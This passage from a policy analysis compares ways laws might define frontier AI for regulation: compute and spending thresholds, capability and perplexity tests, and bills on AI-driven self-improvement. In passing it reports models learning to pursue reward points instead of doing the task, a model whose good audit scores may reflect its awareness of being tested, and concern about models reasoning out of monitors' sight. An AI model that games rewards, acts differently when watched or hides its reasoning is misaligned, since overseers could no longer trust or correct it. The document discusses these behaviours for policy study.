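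Distillation can sharply improve a model's capability with little additional training compute. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned an existing model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by its much larger R1 model. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model with large-scale reinforcement learning, the resulting model solved 47%. Even if each example had contained 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek had used each one twice, the fine-tuning would have taken about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what it took to train the base model. The Center for Data Innovation lists other ways to get a cheaper model from an expensive one, including pruning, which removes parts of a model, and quantization, which stores its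 numbers less precisely.

Developers and users can also use compute after training to get better answers. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, and a user can have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 70-billion-parameter model could write 10,000 tokens of reasoning with about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP. None of this adds to the training compute that the legal test counts. Davidson and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques for improving a model after its main training, including tools and better prompts. They found that most of the gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than twentyfold, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost.

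The growing number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it, while better training methods are a reason to lower it. The right choice depends on the law's purpose. A legislature worried about a specific capability, such as useful help with a biological weapon, needs a threshold that falls as models need less compute to reach that capability. A legislature worried about unknown abilities in the most advanced models needs one that rises with the largest training runs. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes both weapons assistance and loss of control, so its single threshold has to serve both purposes.

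*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives some support to a rising threshold. Better methods let more people reach a given capability, but they also help the developers with the most compute, who will therefore usually reach dangerous capabilities first. A law that covers only those developers gives a government early warning of these capabilities but does little to stop them from spreading later.

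### Compute as a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. One example is Falcon 180B, which was outperformed a year later by Llama 3 8B, a model with less than a twentieth of its parameters. By the formula above, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Llama about 7.2 × 10^23, roughly a fifth as much. The gap in compute is smaller than the gap in parameters because Llama was trained on over four times as much text.

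In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but defend it as a first filter. Regulators would use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then decide on safeguards after further tests. Heim and Koessler know of no better measure for that first step. Compute correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can verify it.

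This is a good defence of California's law, because crossing the threshold there mainly creates a duty to disclose information. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer writes an unnecessary report. It would be a much weaker defence of a ban or a large tax based on compute alone, since no later test would correct the mistake. Hooker's examples also show that a filter can miss a dangerous model, and evaluations that begin above the threshold will never detect it.

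Developers might also add to these errors deliberately by shifting work into stages that the count leaves out, dividing it among separate companies, or choosing whichever reading of an unclear accounting rule gives the lowest total. The American laws close some of these gaps by including later modifications and adding together the revenue of affiliated companies. But each fix makes the count more complicated, and simplicity was one of the main reasons for choosing compute.

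The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared at the governor's request before SB 53 passed, devotes a chapter to the choice of threshold. It compares thresholds based on properties of the developer, the resources used to build the model, the model's measured abilities, and its effect on the world, such as how many people use it. Among the measures of resources, the report finds compute the most attractive at present, but it recommends combining compute with other measures for most purposes. It also advises legislators to plan for replacing the measure as well as updating the number. The report considers generic thresholds based on developer size undesirable, but SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with high revenue.

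### Covering the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate any firm that spends over $1 billion a year on the relevant research avoids several of these problems. A firm above that threshold would still be regulated if it distilled its largest model into a smaller one or moved computation from training to answering questions. No one would have to decide whether a new release is a new model or a modification of an old one.

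Research spending also includes work that a threshold on training runs misses. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development the previous year, and that only a minority of that money went into the final training runs of released models. The rest included experiments the company ran to learn how to train those models. For a government concerned with dangerous research, those experiments are at least as relevant as the final runs.

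Revenue is a worse measure, because a well-funded laboratory can do advanced research for years without selling anything. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a Canary Institute post on the FRONTIER Act, makes this criticism of an earlier federal draft that relied on revenue alone. The post calls the gap the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence had a reported value of $32 billion and almost no public output. The July text of the FRONTIER Act removes the revenue requirement from its lowest tier, but the higher tiers now require spending as well as revenue, so a laboratory that earned nothing would remain in the lowest tier even if it spent $20 billion. California's revenue test leaves a similar gap, since such a laboratory would have to produce transparency reports but would not have to publish a plan for catastrophic risk.

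Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, argues in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that tying coverage to large research investments limits it to a handful of companies and spares start-ups. The bill is still broader than Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal in one respect, because its spending trigger of $1 billion over 36 months averages about $333 million a year. California's SB 27 also uses a spending trigger.

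The FRONTIER Act's definition of spending covers money that a company pays for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. It applies however the company accounts for the money, so recording a payment as an investment instead of an expense doesn't lower the total. A dollar spent on testing a model for dangerous abilities counts the same as a dollar spent on making it more capable. Officials therefore don't have to separate safety research from capabilities research, but a company just below the limit could exceed it because of its safety work.

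The main weakness of a test based on company size is that it misses small developers that produce something dangerous. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Its full research budget was certainly larger and would be a fairer comparison, but the figure shows how little a strong model can cost to train once a team knows what to do. A university group that halves the cost of training would fall even further below any plausible spending limit. Lowering the limit enough to include such groups would bring in thousands of harmless companies and laboratories, and the regulator would again have to judge projects by what they do.

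Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach works best if the most dangerous research is expensive and stays concentrated in a few firms. If algorithmic progress is helping small developers catch up as quickly as Scher suggests, a company test will soon miss much of the dangerous research. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the test could remain useful for longer.

### Who can change the number

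In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can raise or lower the threshold and add other indicators. The AI Act requires it to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. As of August 2026, the threshold had not changed since legislators chose it in 2024.

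California gave no agency the power to change SB 53's definitions. The state's Department of Technology reviews them every year, starting by January 2027, and recommends changes to the legislature, which must pass a new law to adopt them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early design decisions that will shape the state's management of AI risk for years. Requiring legislative approval gives elected representatives control over who bears the law's burdens, but it delays updates to the definitions.

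An earlier federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, also used 10^26 operations, and its definition would have been even slower to change. The Secretary of Energy could have proposed a new definition, but Congress would have had to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

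The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, to review the thresholds at least every two years and set them so that they cover the developers who present catastrophic risk and leave out those who do not. The official must take into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" but can only raise the thresholds. If better methods made a model trained with 10^25 FLOP dangerous, the official could not lower the compute threshold to cover it. *Congress moves at tech pace* suggests reversing this restriction so that the compute threshold can only go down. Allowing changes in both directions would fit the bill's criterion better, since the number of harmless models above the threshold may also grow.

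If regulators only ever raised a compute threshold, the law would cover fewer models and still not address distillation or the compute used to answer users. The old export controls on supercomputers had the same problem, because raising their speed limit did nothing about clusters of slower computers.

A threshold could also rise with the size of the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. It estimates that a definition covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would add only about 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep the category small, which suits a law about the frontier. But older models would fall outside the law as developers trained larger ones, even though the older models had become no safer, and a developer would need to know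 the size of its competitors' training runs to work out whether the law applied to it.

### Three of the test projects

The large company's training run is easy to classify under every law in the table because it far exceeds 10^26 FLOP. The state laws apply to American developers as soon as they begin training. If the company earns more than $500 million a year, it must also publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk. A start-up with rich investors but no sales would have fewer duties in California for an identical, equally dangerous run.

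Compute thresholds would not cover the distilled model. Suppose the start-up fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens written by a frontier model. The training takes about 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP. If the frontier model uses a trillion parameters for each token, writing the text takes another 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Even with the 8-billion-parameter model's original training included, the total would probably be under 10^24 FLOP, far below the American and European thresholds. A rule would cover the start-up only if it also counted the frontier model's own training, and that rule would also cover anyone who trained a small customer-service model on a chatbot's answers. New York's original clause on distillation would not have covered the start-up either, because the start-up would have spent far less than the clause's $5 million threshold.

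More compute does not always bring a model within the law. Training ESM3, a protein model EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP, ten times the special threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order but only a hundredth of the general one. The state laws would probably exclude the invented biology company's protein model even at 10^27 FLOP, because it is designed for one kind of output and so is not a foundation model. The EU's presumption likewise applies only to general-purpose models. A legislature could cover this project by restoring a lower threshold for biological data, but that would also cover a good deal of ordinary drug research.

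## Model capability as the legal test

Capability is the natural legal test for dangerous AI because legislators are worried about what a model can do. A capability test would cover a cheap model that could help someone build a weapon and exclude an expensive one that could not. The Center for Data Innovation points out that laws based on compute may apply different rules to two models with identical abilities.

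In December 2026 Anthropic gave legislators another reason to look beyond compute. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that these included models that advanced the frontier. If the statutory counting method also puts them below 10^26 FLOP, they are not frontier models under the California or New York laws. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25.

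A capability test requires a finished model, and by the time one exists the research is over. Many research projects never produce a model worth testing, because their result is a method that someone else will use.

### The European definition

Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition doesn't list specific abilities or set a minimum score. The Act classifies a model with such capabilities as having "systemic risk", and it presumes a model has them if its training compute exceeds a threshold. The Center for Data Innovation likes the definition because it adjusts as the technology advances.

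To rebut the presumption, a developer submits arguments and evidence with its notification to the Commission. The developer bears the burden of proof, which is sensible because it has the model and the test results. But to show that a model is inferior, the developer has to know which models to compare it with, and the definition doesn't specify them.

Which models the law covers depends on how "most advanced" is defined, as Anthropic's own figures illustrate. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic runs its own version of it. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4, its Opus 5.5 scores 177.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. An unreleased Anthropic model from November scores 186.3. If "most advanced" means the single best model on the market, OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't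 cover GPT-6.2 Astra because it is three points behind, which would be absurd. If the phrase includes models that companies use only internally, no model on the market matches the leader. The sensible reading is a group of models near the top, but someone would have to decide how wide that group is.

Part of that three-point gap may come from how the models were tested, since Anthropic ran Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. A developer trying to rebut the presumption could choose a less favourable configuration for its own model, and the Commission would need enough expertise to notice.

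The definition also does not set a date for the comparison. If models are compared with the most advanced ones at the time, older models will drop out of the category without becoming any safer, as they would under a rising compute threshold. For known dangers, it would be better to name the abilities and set a level for each. The EU's code of practice for developers partly does this by narrowing systemic risk to four kinds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on the abilities relevant to such risks and to update it regularly.

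### Bans defined by their outcome

Some campaigners want to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They sometimes define AGI by its worst possible outcome, as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025) argues in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* that a ban defined only by this outcome could not work, because it would not apply until extinction had happened and nobody was left to enforce it.

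She proposes instead to prohibit the conditions that make the outcome possible, and to hold developers liable for creating them, whatever they intended. Other laws already do this. Under European data protection law, a company can be fined for poor security even if nobody has broken in, and American export-control law makes it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, regardless of intent. For AI, she suggests thresholds for abilities such as replicating without human help, acquiring resources on a large scale, or deceiving people systematically, though only as illustrations.

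Hernandez takes her model from arms control, which uses numerical thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that carries 500 kg for 300 km. This makes arms control sound slightly stricter than it is. Inspectors use the 8 kg figure to decide how much missing plutonium should alarm them. It does not ban larger stocks, and states with civil nuclear programmes hold far more. Even so, two hostile governments can both check the figure by weighing the material.

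She wrote partly in answer to TsviBT, who had asked whether vague definitions of AGI are a problem when courts handle vague definitions all the time. She replies that society survives a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about what counts as AGI. She also expects an AGI ban to be modelled on the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, which is enforced mainly through fines and covers selling or using systems but not developing them. Companies would then treat the ban as they treat tax law, keeping just within its wording while defeating perhaps 80% of its purpose.

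One commenter on her post wanted someone to pay lawyers and alignment researchers to draft a workable ban together. The definition she attacks covers systems that *could* lead to extinction, and a law can prohibit creating a risk before any harm occurs, as laws against reckless driving do. The larger problem is that nobody can show in court that a particular training run could end in extinction, and experts who have studied the question for years disagree about it.

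Hernandez's own thresholds also have problems. Regulators can weigh plutonium before anyone builds a bomb, but an ability to deceive exists only once someone has trained the model, and its measured level depends on the test. Developers could also game a precise threshold. Hernandez predicts that companies would do this with a compute cap, and a developer could likewise train a model to score just below a published limit on replication. She is right that a ban needs a measurable precursor, but it is much less clear that anyone has found one.

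### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 the two leading American laboratories argued in public over a candidate measure of capability. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Suppose a model reads a passage and assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually come next. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, which means the model was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, here about 1.39, and call it log-perplexity or loss.

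The measurement comes at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities arise mainly from better prediction, so a single number might track general intelligence even when nobody has thought to test for them. The measure also doesn't saturate, as benchmarks do once models answer nearly everything correctly. Because developers have the number before reinforcement learning begins, they could stop before that stage, which may carry risks of its own.

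In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. He suggests "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they reached a definite milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

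OpenAI's models are close to that window. On OpenAI's scale, GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761 and an unreleased model from November is at 0.732. The testing organization METR fitted a trend to OpenAI's data, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If progress from the November model continued at the faster rate, its successors would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

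Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and said that passing each capability threshold should require proof of adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. A statute has to answer those questions, although companies negotiating a voluntary agreement can leave them for later.

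Perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/16. If the word is one token, the perplexity on it is 16. If another company's model splits the same word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, though the prediction is no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. Measuring perplexity per character instead of per token would remove this distortion, but regulators would still need a common text to test on. OpenAI measured its models on part of its own code, which other companies can't see. If a regulator published the text, developers could train on it.

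### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and welcomed the idea of shared measures. He values loss as a research tool and as a way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which now produces much of what models can do. The figures he used, as 机器之心 reports them, make this plain. The losses of the two companies are on different scales, so only comparisons within a company mean anything:

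| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index (Anthropic's version) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

A legal limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored twelve points higher. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), finds the same weakness in OpenAI's chart. Loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a regulator who tracked only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

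In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a line that predicts a model's capability index from its release date and its log-perplexity, corrected for differences in tokens. Models with the same perplexity gained 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points gained by the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On these figures, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result necessarily transfers to the leading closed models. A cap would also change behaviour, since developers would put more effort into whatever it did not restrict.

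Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make loss look worse. They could change how they reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) at the end of pretraining, add other training goals, or neglect the format of the test text, and still get an equally good model after reinforcement learning. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but may be as capable as any other. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company loses nothing by raising it. To lower a score on the finished model's abilities, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors. This seems the most damaging of the three objections for a legislator, because a tax or cap would give companies a reason to manipulate loss that they don't have when it is only used in a research chart.

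The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan believes is more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and an error in how an environment awards points can teach a model to pursue points instead of doing the task as intended. He offers some evidence that larger pretrained models behave better. In automated audits of four models that went through the same later training, the average score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10, 2.79 and finally 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

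The evidence comes from only four models, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness that it was being tested, so some of its good conduct may have been a response to the tests. OpenAI fears that stronger pretraining could instead make models harder to monitor, by letting them do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan accepts that this happens, but he expects the monitoring models to improve too.

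He proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding measures of the finished model's capability, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI contributes to AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly argues that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores. Combining these measures would make the test harder to game than loss alone, but companies would find it harder to predict whether they were over the limit, and the result would be awkward to multiply by a tax rate.

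### What Congress is considering

Names are a poor guide to what American law covers. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. Altman and Brockman use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so a spam filter is "Super Intelligence" in the order's sense but not in theirs. If Congress taxed "superintelligence research" without defining it, a company could reasonably argue that the tax applied to nobody, and an official that it applied to every computer science department in the country.

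Two federal proposals from the first week of December 2026 would regulate AI models based on evaluations of the models themselves. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues report that both proposals, like the revised FRONTIER Act, would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, with power to block dangerous models.

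An approval system accepts the timing problem. The regulator tests a finished model and decides whether to allow its public release, much as drug regulators do with new drugs. This works for harm caused by customers, such as those who use a model for help with weapons. It does less about models used only inside the company, as Anthropic's strongest model was in November. The evaluators that the SAFE AI draft would place inside companies could see such models, which is a good reason to prefer that part of the draft if the worry is the research itself.

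The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. This is the closest any of the bills comes to regulating the pace of research, but its effect depends entirely on how capability is measured. OpenAI released GPT-4o and o3 less than a year apart. Loss improved by only 0.002 between the two models, while the score on Anthropic's version of the capability index rose by 22 points. An annual limit of ten points on the index would have delayed o3, whereas nearly any limit based on loss would have allowed its release.

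Which models the limit covers is just as important. Between August and November 2026, the top score among Anthropic's unreleased models rose from 175.8 to 186.3 on its index. A limit on released models alone would not have applied to that growth until Anthropic released the improved models. A limit on internal models would apply to it, but only if the company tested each new model promptly and reported the scores honestly.

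### The large run and the optimizer

The large company among the six test projects cannot know before it starts whether its model will pass a capability test. It can make a reasonable guess, because loss follows fairly regular trends as training runs grow, and it can watch the loss fall during the run. If the law set a perplexity limit, the company could therefore see the limit approaching and stop in time. It is much harder to forecast what reinforcement learning will add afterwards. Under an approval system like the MONITOR Act's, the company might spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that would still exist even though the company could not release it.

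No test of this kind would cover the university group whose new optimizer halves the cost of training. Its experimental models are small and bad at nearly everything, so they would pass any evaluation. Any danger would appear later, in somebody else's model. Suppose that doubling effective compute lowers log-perplexity by 3%. A developer that used the optimizer on a run like GPT-6.2 Astra's would lower the model's log-perplexity from 0.761 to about 0.738, most of the way to that of OpenAI's unreleased November model. A capability law would then apply to the developer, but the university group would owe nothing and need no licence. To cover the group, officials would have to estimate how much its method might add to models that nobody has trained yet.

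## Defining self-improvement and frontier research in recent bills

Several bills and proposals from late 2026 would regulate the use of AI to build better AI, rather than test finished models. They come closer to regulating research than laws on models do, but they can also cover a lot of ordinary programming, because AI companies now give much of that work to their own models.

### Why lawmakers turned to the activity

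In 1965 the mathematician I.J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, connects this idea to the term recursive self-improvement (RSI), which people now use mostly for AI that writes code without human supervision.

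Figures from the companies have made self-improvement look less remote. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) report in *How to govern self-improving AI* that Anthropic's models write more than 80% of the code the company adds to its codebase, up from a few percent in early 2025, and that AI leads 26% of its AI research and development. At OpenAI, the amount of work AI agents did per researcher, measured in workdays, grew elevenfold in five months. METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

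METR's finding is the most important of these, but it has weaknesses. Anthropic commissioned the report and, as Salvaggio points out, redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. According to invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the company was also about to go public and so had an interest in showing rapid progress. The share of code is a poor guide to the share of research, since much of a company's code is unrelated to research and choosing which experiment to run may take no code.

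Even so, a legislator who takes these figures seriously has a reason to look beyond released models, because a company can use a new model to develop the next one months before it sells either. Josh Becker, the California state senator behind SB 27, said at the bill's launch that AI's capabilities were outpacing people's ability to control it and that competition was pushing safety checks aside (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

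### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Definitions of RSI differ most on whether people may take part. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) describes it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance". Ginns and colleagues give a more exact definition, in which an AI system changes itself or its successor and no person takes part at any stage, from proposing the change to testing and implementing it.

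The definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* covers a system that can improve its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable. The system then uses the improved version to make further improvements, and the definition does not mention people.

A company might have AI agents design, run and grade every experiment, with a manager approving the results each Friday. If the definition of RSI requires the absence of people, the company could stay outside the law by keeping the manager, however little the manager understood of the agents' work. The Institute's definition would cover the company, which is surely the better result.

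But that definition depends heavily on the word "meaningfully". If an agent fixes a fault in the training software and makes training 2% more efficient, few people would call that a meaningful gain in capability. Yet thirty-five such fixes would double the efficiency of training, because 1.02^35 is almost exactly 2. An official who assessed each fix separately would miss this gain, but treating every fix as meaningful would mean regulating software maintenance.

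Salvaggio asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. When Claude writes code for the next Claude, the model doing the work does not change, and any improvement appears in a different model. A ban on AI that improves "itself" might therefore not apply to what legislators are worried about. Ginns and colleagues avoid this by adding "or its successor", though a company's model could also help build a competitor's model, which that wording might not cover.

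The Institute acknowledges that there is no agreement on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Krystal Jackson, its director for AI security research, examines how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

### Where routine work ends

The effects of self-improvement depend on what the AI is improving. A chatbot that corrects a mistake in its draft has improved its own answer, but the effect ends with the conversation. An AI can also help retrain a model, write the tests that score it, or decide which experiments researchers should run next. These tasks have more lasting effects. Companies already use AI for all of them to some extent, with very different degrees of human involvement.

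Some of this work doesn't look like AI research. Developers train models in simulated workplaces, each with a task, a set of documents and a way of scoring the result. To build one for buying a company with borrowed money, someone has to learn how an expert does it. invertedpassion lists interviewing the expert among the steps that AI agents could speed up. An agent that interviews a banker about buyouts is helping to improve a later model, but an inspector might mistake the transcript for market research.

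Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) gives examples closer to the usual idea of self-improvement. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to generate candidate algorithms, scores them automatically and keeps the better ones. Google has used it for data-centre scheduling and chip design as well as AI training. OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to monitor and debug the model's own training. The article classifies all the public cases as partial self-improvement because people still do some of the work in each round.

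It proposes five levels, with stricter rules at each:

| Level | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimizes automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and saved logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limited resources and compulsory outside testing |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | Special licence and continuous audit |
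| 5 | Completes the whole cycle of self-improvement | No unsupervised development, in principle; international review of every experiment |

A graded scheme is better than a single line because confusing two neighbouring levels does less harm than confusing permitted research with banned research. But it still needs a way to measure AI's share of the research. If "most of the research and development" means most of the code, Anthropic is at level 4 and would need a special licence, since its models write over 80% of its code. If it means most of the projects, AI leads only 26% of the work, which suggests level 3, where the company wouldn't need one.

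Ginns and colleagues would classify individual actions instead. Before a project begins, human researchers would sort the actions they expect the AI to take into tiers of risk. Routine work would go ahead at full speed. Actions that are harder to reverse, such as changing the process that trains the next model or the tests that judge it, would need a written justification and human approval. The AI could act only through a gateway that records everything it does and can stop it immediately, and a model from a second company would help monitor it.

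This means nobody has to decide whether a whole project is "recursive". An inspector can find a changed training process in the records. But the company's own researchers would classify the changes, under pressure to call them routine. The proposal also depends on a lot that does not exist yet. When Ginns and colleagues worked through five imagined incidents, the proposed structure stopped three before they took effect.

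### What AB 1 and SB 27 would do

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced several bills on advanced AI, none of which is law. AB 1, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would amend SB 53, the state's existing frontier AI law. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), the bill would have evaluators work inside the companies, strengthen enforcement, lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, and treat recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a catastrophic risk.

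That last change is significant because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by its result, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while RSI is a process that may or may not end in harm. By naming RSI, the legislature would no longer have to show how a particular automated experiment could injure anyone.

AB 1 can work with a somewhat vague definition of RSI because it mainly requires developers to plan for the risk and report on it. A company unsure whether its agents are engaged in RSI can describe what they do and let the evaluators judge. The consequences would be much heavier under SB 11, another of the bills, which would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The same company would have to stop work if its agents' activity counted as self-improvement.

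The fullest account of SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). According to this analysis, the bill's main limits apply to frontier research and development in general, including work that people do themselves. An official could therefore apply them without deciding whether any of the work was recursive self-improvement. News coverage tends to describe the bill more narrowly, as a limit on self-improvement. Lifland and colleagues work with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and have advised one of the bill's sponsors.

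The bill covers "very large frontier developers". A developer qualifies if it has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill targets five laboratories.

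From 1 April 2027, such a developer could use no more than a certain percentage of its computing power for frontier research, but the text leaves that percentage blank. Training, experiments and running AI agents would all count towards the cap.

The developer would also have to wait before using a new frontier model in its own research. The wait would start at the last change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). During the wait, the developer could still train the model, evaluate it, sell access to it, or run it for safety and security. It could not use the model internally to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models. The length of the wait is also blank.

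Companies often adjust a model after its main training, and each adjustment would restart the wait. A company that updated its model weekly could never use the latest version for research, though it could presumably save a copy, leave it unchanged and use it once the wait was over. It would therefore have to keep good records of which version its researchers were using.

From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of progress in other ways or set a minimum share of computing for safety. It would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The bill would thus leave much of the definition to this office.

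The timetable is ambitious because the legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, less than three months before the first limits would apply. California bills ordinarily take effect the following January. An earlier date usually requires an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

### Counting research compute

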